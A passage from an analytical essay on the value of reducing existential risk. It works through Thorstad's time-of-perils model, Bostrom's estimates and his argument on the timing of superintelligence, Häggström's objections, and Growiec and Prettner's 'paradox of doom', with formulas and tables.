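Removing this century's risk completely is worth only v, the value of one century, because the same risk returns in the next. Cutting this century's risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the permanent risk is high. If the risk is 20 percent every century, cutting this century's to 19 percent is worth 0.05v. If it is 2 percent every century, cutting this century's to 1 percent is worth 0.5v. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) calls this a "dialectical flip", because people who stress how dangerous the world is may be supporting their opponents' case.

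Making the cut last longer doesn't help much while risk stays high. In Thorstad's model, if the risk is otherwise 20 percent per century, cutting it by 10 percent in every future century is worth only 0.56v. A 10 percent cut that lasts ten centuries is worth nearly as much, 0.48v, because humanity would probably not survive long enough to benefit from the rest. Even a permanent 90 percent cut is worth only 45v. Arvo Muñoz Morán has extended the model to effects that persist for a limited time and to risks that follow different paths.

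Prevention is still important. If ten billion people live on Earth, v is a trillion years of human life, so a 1 percent cut in this century's risk is worth ten billion years. Thorstad accepts that prevention may be well worth paying for, and some efforts may be justified by their benefits to people alive today. He denies only that prevention has astronomical value if risk stays high permanently.

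### When risk falls

The result changes completely if the danger is temporary. Let the risk be r for N centuries, counting this one, and s in every century after that. Thorstad shows that cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s

The first part is the benefit during the dangerous period, which can't exceed fv. The second part is the extra chance of getting through that period, multiplied by the value of the safe future beyond it. With r at 20 percent, the value in multiples of fv is:

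| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 16 | 3.6 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 160 | 28 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 2,000 | 1,600 | 269 | 1 |

Thorstad draws two conditions from the formula. The dangerous period must be short, and the later risk must be very low. If either fails, the value of prevention drops back towards that of the constant-risk model. (His text says that a 10 percent cut is worth 160v when danger lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.1 percent. His own formula gives 16v for that case, and 160v only at 0.01 percent.)

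*High risk, low reward*, the published version of his argument, explains the first condition with an example. Someone who faces a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of a weekend, and can expect a long life afterwards, should try very hard to survive it. Someone who faces the same chance every day for a year will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

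The formula also implies that whether a high risk today strengthens the case for prevention depends on how long the danger lasts. If it lasts one century and a safe future follows, doubling the risk doubles the value of reducing it by a given percentage. If it lasts ten centuries, that value rises with the risk until the risk reaches about 10 percent a century, then falls, because people who get through this century must still survive nine more dangerous ones. The dialectical flip therefore applies only to people who expect the danger to last.

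Preventing a catastrophe now can be worth far more if risk later declines, even if the decline is gradual and too slow to give humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely. The three invented curves from the discussion of survival models all start at 0.1 percent a year. Over the next million years, humanity can expect to survive for 1,000 years if the hazard stays constant, about 440,000 if it shrinks as 1/(1 + t/100), with t in years, and about 870,000 if it halves every century. Under the second curve, catastrophe is eventually certain, but preventing one now would still be worth hundreds of times more than under the constant hazard.

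### What Thorstad leaves open about AI

Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI might end the time of perils when objecting to the hypothesis. In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Thorstad claims only that arguments "which do not appeal to AI" are too weak to support the hypothesis in the form its defenders need.

This concession is narrow, because he doesn't grant that aligned AI would make humanity safe. His doubts about rapid self-improvement, in a separate paper, count against some versions of that idea. But someone who expects AI to bring the later risk close to zero can accept every step of his model and still think preventing catastrophe has astronomical value.

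AI fits the first condition well if most of its danger comes during the transition, since the transition would last years or decades. The second condition concerns the residual hazard, which is the risk s per century after the transition. If the transition ends in catastrophe with probability q, cutting q by a fraction f is worth about fqv/s. With q at 10 percent, that is 1,000fv if s is 0.01 percent and 10fv if s is 1 percent. People who agree about the danger of the transition can therefore disagree by a factor of 100 about the value of reducing it, because they disagree about the risk afterwards.

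The same reasoning suggests that the residual hazard, s, also deserves attention. The expected value of the future is roughly (1 − q)v/s. Cutting q from 10 to 9 percent raises that value by 1.1 percent, while a permanent 10 percent cut in s raises it by 11 percent. Thorstad doubts that anyone today can affect the risks of distant centuries, and for most policies he is surely right. Decisions about how to govern advanced AI might be an exception if institutions built on AI could last for millions of years, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue.

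### Whether a later fall would be surprising

Thorstad presents the time of perils as a striking claim that needs strong support. One reply is that anyone who thinks risk is now 20 percent a century must already accept the more striking half of the claim, that risk has recently risen far above its historical level. If risk had always been 20 percent a century, humanity would have had about one chance in 10^194 of lasting 200,000 years. After such a rise, a return to the old level is not obviously stranger than staying at the new one. The return would also satisfy Thorstad's second condition, because Ord puts natural risk at 0.01 percent a century.

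Many dangers to individual people follow this pattern. An infection or an operation raises someone's risk of dying for a while, and if they survive, the risk often returns to about its earlier level. But this comparison supports the reply less well than it seems to. Humanity's danger has risen because people learned how to make powerful weapons, and they won't recover from that knowledge as they would from an infection. Some illnesses also raise a person's risk permanently. And the past record of low risk fits several other paths, including a steady rise and a single permanent jump.

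Preventing catastrophe has astronomical value only if risk falls soon and very far, which is a much narrower hypothesis than "risk will fall". Imagining a traveller who wakes up in the 41st century and finds the world safer doesn't show that this will happen, because the example assumes that humanity has survived, which selects for the safer possibilities.

Still, the hypothesis that risk will fall can dominate the calculation even if a forecaster isn't convinced by it. Suppose someone gives a 99 percent chance to a permanent risk of 20 percent a century, and a 1 percent chance to one century at that risk followed by a risk of 0.01 percent a century. A cut in this century's risk is then worth 0.99 × fv + 0.01 × 2,000fv, or about 21fv, and nearly all of that comes from the unlikely possibility. That possibility contributes more than the other unless its probability is below about 1 in 2,000.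 Weak arguments for a fall aren't enough to justify a probability that low, which would take good arguments that risk will stay high. The strength of the case for a fall still matters, though, because someone certain of the fall would value the same cut at 2,000fv instead of 21fv.

Critics also object that it is odd to assume a constant risk for a growing civilisation. Killing everyone should get harder as humanity spreads out, if its parts can survive independently. Engineers have often cut a machine's failure rate by a factor of thousands, and people actively try to keep their civilisation from failing. These are reasonable grounds for expecting some hazards to fall a long way, but they don't apply to a danger that any one person could set off for everyone.

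### Estimates that leave out later risk

Estimates of the value of reducing existential risk can also depend on an unstated hazard curve. In 2013, Bostrom supposed that a billion people could live on Earth for another billion years, or 10^16 lives in total. He concluded that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. In his paper on moral mathematics, Thorstad replies that the calculation works only if the reduction applies to the cumulative risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk must stay below about two in a million per century. This seemingly tiny reduction could therefore require making every century around 100,000 times safer than many philosophers who make such arguments think this one is.

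Bostrom's multiplication is sound if humanity would be safe after the present danger. Otherwise, Thorstad points out, the benefit depends on cooperation between generations that can't negotiate with one another. If the target is a risk of one in a million per century, one generation that runs a 10 percent risk adds about as much risk as 100,000 generations that meet the target.

Thorstad's second example is a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the value of preventing engineered pandemics. They imagined spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological extinction by 1 percent, and assumed that Earth would have a population of ten billion for the next million years. If the biological risk is 2 percent a century, each year of life saved costs 12.5 cents. Thorstad adds the other dangers that could end humanity during that million years, and counts only the reduction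 in this century's risk. With a total risk of 20 percent in every century, the cost rises to $250. By his estimate, global health charities can save a year of life for about $100.

The 2,000-fold increase comes from assuming that the other dangers never decline. If the total risk is 20 percent this century and 0.01 percent in each later century, the same programme saves a year of life for about 20 cents. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figure is therefore close to right if the time of perils is short, but far too optimistic otherwise.

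### How much each future century is worth

So far, every century has had the same value. If populations grow or lives improve, later centuries are worth more, and so is reaching them. Thorstad works out the value of a 10 percent cut in this century's risk for several patterns of growth:

| How value grows | Constant risk of 20% a century | Constant risk of 0.2% a century |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.1v | 0.1v |
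| In proportion to time | 0.5v | 50v |
| With the square of time | 4.5v | 49,950v |
| With the cube of time | 60.5v | 75 million v |

The last row roughly describes a civilisation that settles space in all directions at a steady speed. In each case with growth, a high permanent risk makes prevention much less valuable, because humanity is unlikely to reach the best centuries.

These patterns all start slowly. Suppose instead that the value of a century jumps to a billion times today's and stays there, perhaps because a civilisation quickly learns to use far more of the sun's energy. If the jump came next century, a 10 percent cut in this century's risk would be worth about 80 million v, even at a permanent risk of 20 percent per century. If the jump came 50 centuries later, the cut would be worth about 1,100v, and if it came 100 centuries later, the jump would add almost nothing. Thorstad's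 conclusion that pessimism rules out astronomical value therefore depends on growth being slow or late, as well as on risk staying high.

Thorstad also gives a reason to expect little growth. Estimates of the number of future people often start from how many a planet or galaxy could support, but people stopped having as many children as they could feed long ago. He cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. William MacAskill's scenario, in which ten billion people live on Earth at any time for 500 million years, implies 50 million billion. The projection is a good reason not to assume that people will fill whatever space is available. However, it is also bold to assume that fertility will stay below replacement for many centuries, and Thorstad allows that the demographers may be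 wrong.

Thorstad also tests a model by Christian Tarsney that is much more optimistic about settlement. Tarsney compares spending a million dollars on global health with spending it on preventing extinction during the next thousand years. He assumes that humanity then expands through space at a tenth of the speed of light. Preventing extinction is the better choice if the later hazard is below about 1.3 percent a century. Thorstad instead supposes that settlers take a thousand years to fill each new world before moving on, which slows expansion twentyfold and lowers the threshold to about 0.15 percent a century. This stricter threshold is still well above Ord's estimate of natural risk, so preventing extinction would be the better choice at either speed if man-made risk became negligible.

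Thorstad notes that digital minds might behave differently from people, since their designers could make them value expansion. Advanced AI could then raise the value of future centuries and also change the chance of reaching them. The size of that increase in value would depend on whether the lives of digital minds matter morally, which is a question we can't answer with a survival model.

### Counting only people alive today

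The hazard curve of the distant future matters much less to someone who considers only people already living. Bostrom (2026) takes this view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and asks how large a risk of universal death those people should accept to get superintelligence. He likens the decision to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive is going to die anyway.

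His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. World life expectancy is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so he gives the average person another 40 years. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and hold everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy as long as

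(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below about 97 percent. This is the point at which the two options give the same life expectancy, and Bostrom doesn't recommend accepting such a risk if waiting could reduce it.

The table shows how much the figure depends on Bostrom's assumptions. He uses the 3 percent discount rate and the measure of diminishing value in later versions of his model. The thresholds come from applying each change separately to the simple comparison.

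| Assumption | Highest risk at which launching beats never launching |
|---|---|
| Basic case | 97% |
| Extra years become less valuable as life gets longer | 93% |
| Existential risk stays at 20% a century after the launch | 88% |
| People discount future years at 3% a year | 44% |
| Superintelligence adds only 20 years of life | 33% |

The third row is the most relevant to the hazard curve. A permanent risk of 20 percent a century makes prevention about 2,000 times less valuable in Thorstad's model than a risk that falls to 0.01 percent after this century. That difference hardly affects Bostrom's result, because even a few extra centuries are a huge gain for someone with 40 years left. His conclusion depends much more on whether superintelligence would cure ageing and on how much people value years of life centuries from now.

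The argument for waiting also changes if only living people count. Humanity as a whole might face a hazard of 0.1 percent a year from causes other than AI, but an average person with 40 years left faces about 2.5 percent a year. With q at 10 percent, waiting another year raises the life expectancy of people now alive only if q falls by more than about 2.2 percentage points. For humanity's survival, the threshold was 0.09 points. McAleese's guess that safety research lowers the risk by one point a year falls between the two thresholds, so delay would improve humanity's chance of survival but lower the life expectancy of people alive today.

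Within the present population, old and seriously ill people have the most to gain from an early launch of superintelligence, while the young have more time to wait for a safer one. The view that life beyond about 70 adds little value would favour longer delays, but Bostrom rejects it. He thinks extra years seem unappealing now mainly because old age brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also lists many ways an attempt to pause AI could go wrong, and says that his analysis doesn't imply any particular policy on its own.

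In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls this restriction a "deniability clause". He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish the case for speed first and leave future generations for later work. He also objects that the model measures wellbeing and leaves out most of what people want. Many people care about generations not yet born, and he expects few would accept even a 1 percent chance of being killed by AI in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom also doesn't mention consent, and Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anybody takes such a risk.

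Häggström's objection about future people is decisive for anyone who gives them substantial weight and expects the later hazard to be low. On that view, extinction destroys far more than the lives of those who die in it, and a few decades of delay loses little by comparison. His claim about what people would accept is a plausible guess that surveys could test. The point about consent holds even if Bostrom's arithmetic is right, because raising everyone's life expectancy doesn't give one person the right to take a gamble for everybody else.

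### Whether fear of extinction discourages prevention

One reason Stern gives future benefits less weight is that humanity might go extinct. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues that if people come to believe extinction is likely, they will therefore care less about the future and become less willing to pay to prevent extinction.

Their model separates the yearly chance m that an individual dies from the yearly chance M that humanity goes extinct. A purely selfish person gives a benefit one year away a weight of (1 − M)(1 − m), since either event would prevent them from enjoying it. Someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves can largely ignore m, because children replace those who die. In a population of constant size, the weight is then 1 − M. Extinction leaves no descendants to benefit, so M remains in the discount rate however unselfish people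 are.

If people raise their estimate of M from 0.1 to 1 percent a year, the weight they give to a benefit 50 years away falls from 95 to 61 percent. A sea wall or a long research programme then becomes harder to justify. The one exception Growiec and Prettner allow is a project that people believe would lower the risk of extinction itself, which they might still support because its success would also make the future worth more.

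That exception is very large, because any project to prevent extinction aims to lower the risk. Whether the paradox holds depends on how long people expect the danger to last. Growiec and Prettner assume that M is constant. Halving a permanent risk of 1 percent a year extends humanity's expected survival from 100 years to 200, while halving a permanent risk of 0.1 percent extends it from 1,000 to 2,000. Halving the risk therefore adds less time in the more dangerous world, as the paradox predicts. But if the danger lasts only ten years and a safe future follows, halving a risk of 1 percent a year raises the chance of reaching that future by 4.7 percentage points, while halving a risk of 0.1 percent raises it by 0.5 points. In that case, halving the higher risk is more than nine times as valuable.

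The paradox is also a weak explanation for why governments spend so little on prevention now. Growiec and Prettner themselves observe that political decisions seem to treat extinction risk as roughly zero, and a risk people ignore can't make them impatient. Economic models typically use discount rates of around 5 percent a year, so even Stern's 0.1 percent would add little. The effect could become important among people who expect AI to bring a hazard of several percent a year. They would have reason to prioritize the present if they expect that hazard to be permanent, and to spend heavily on surviving it if they expect it to pass.
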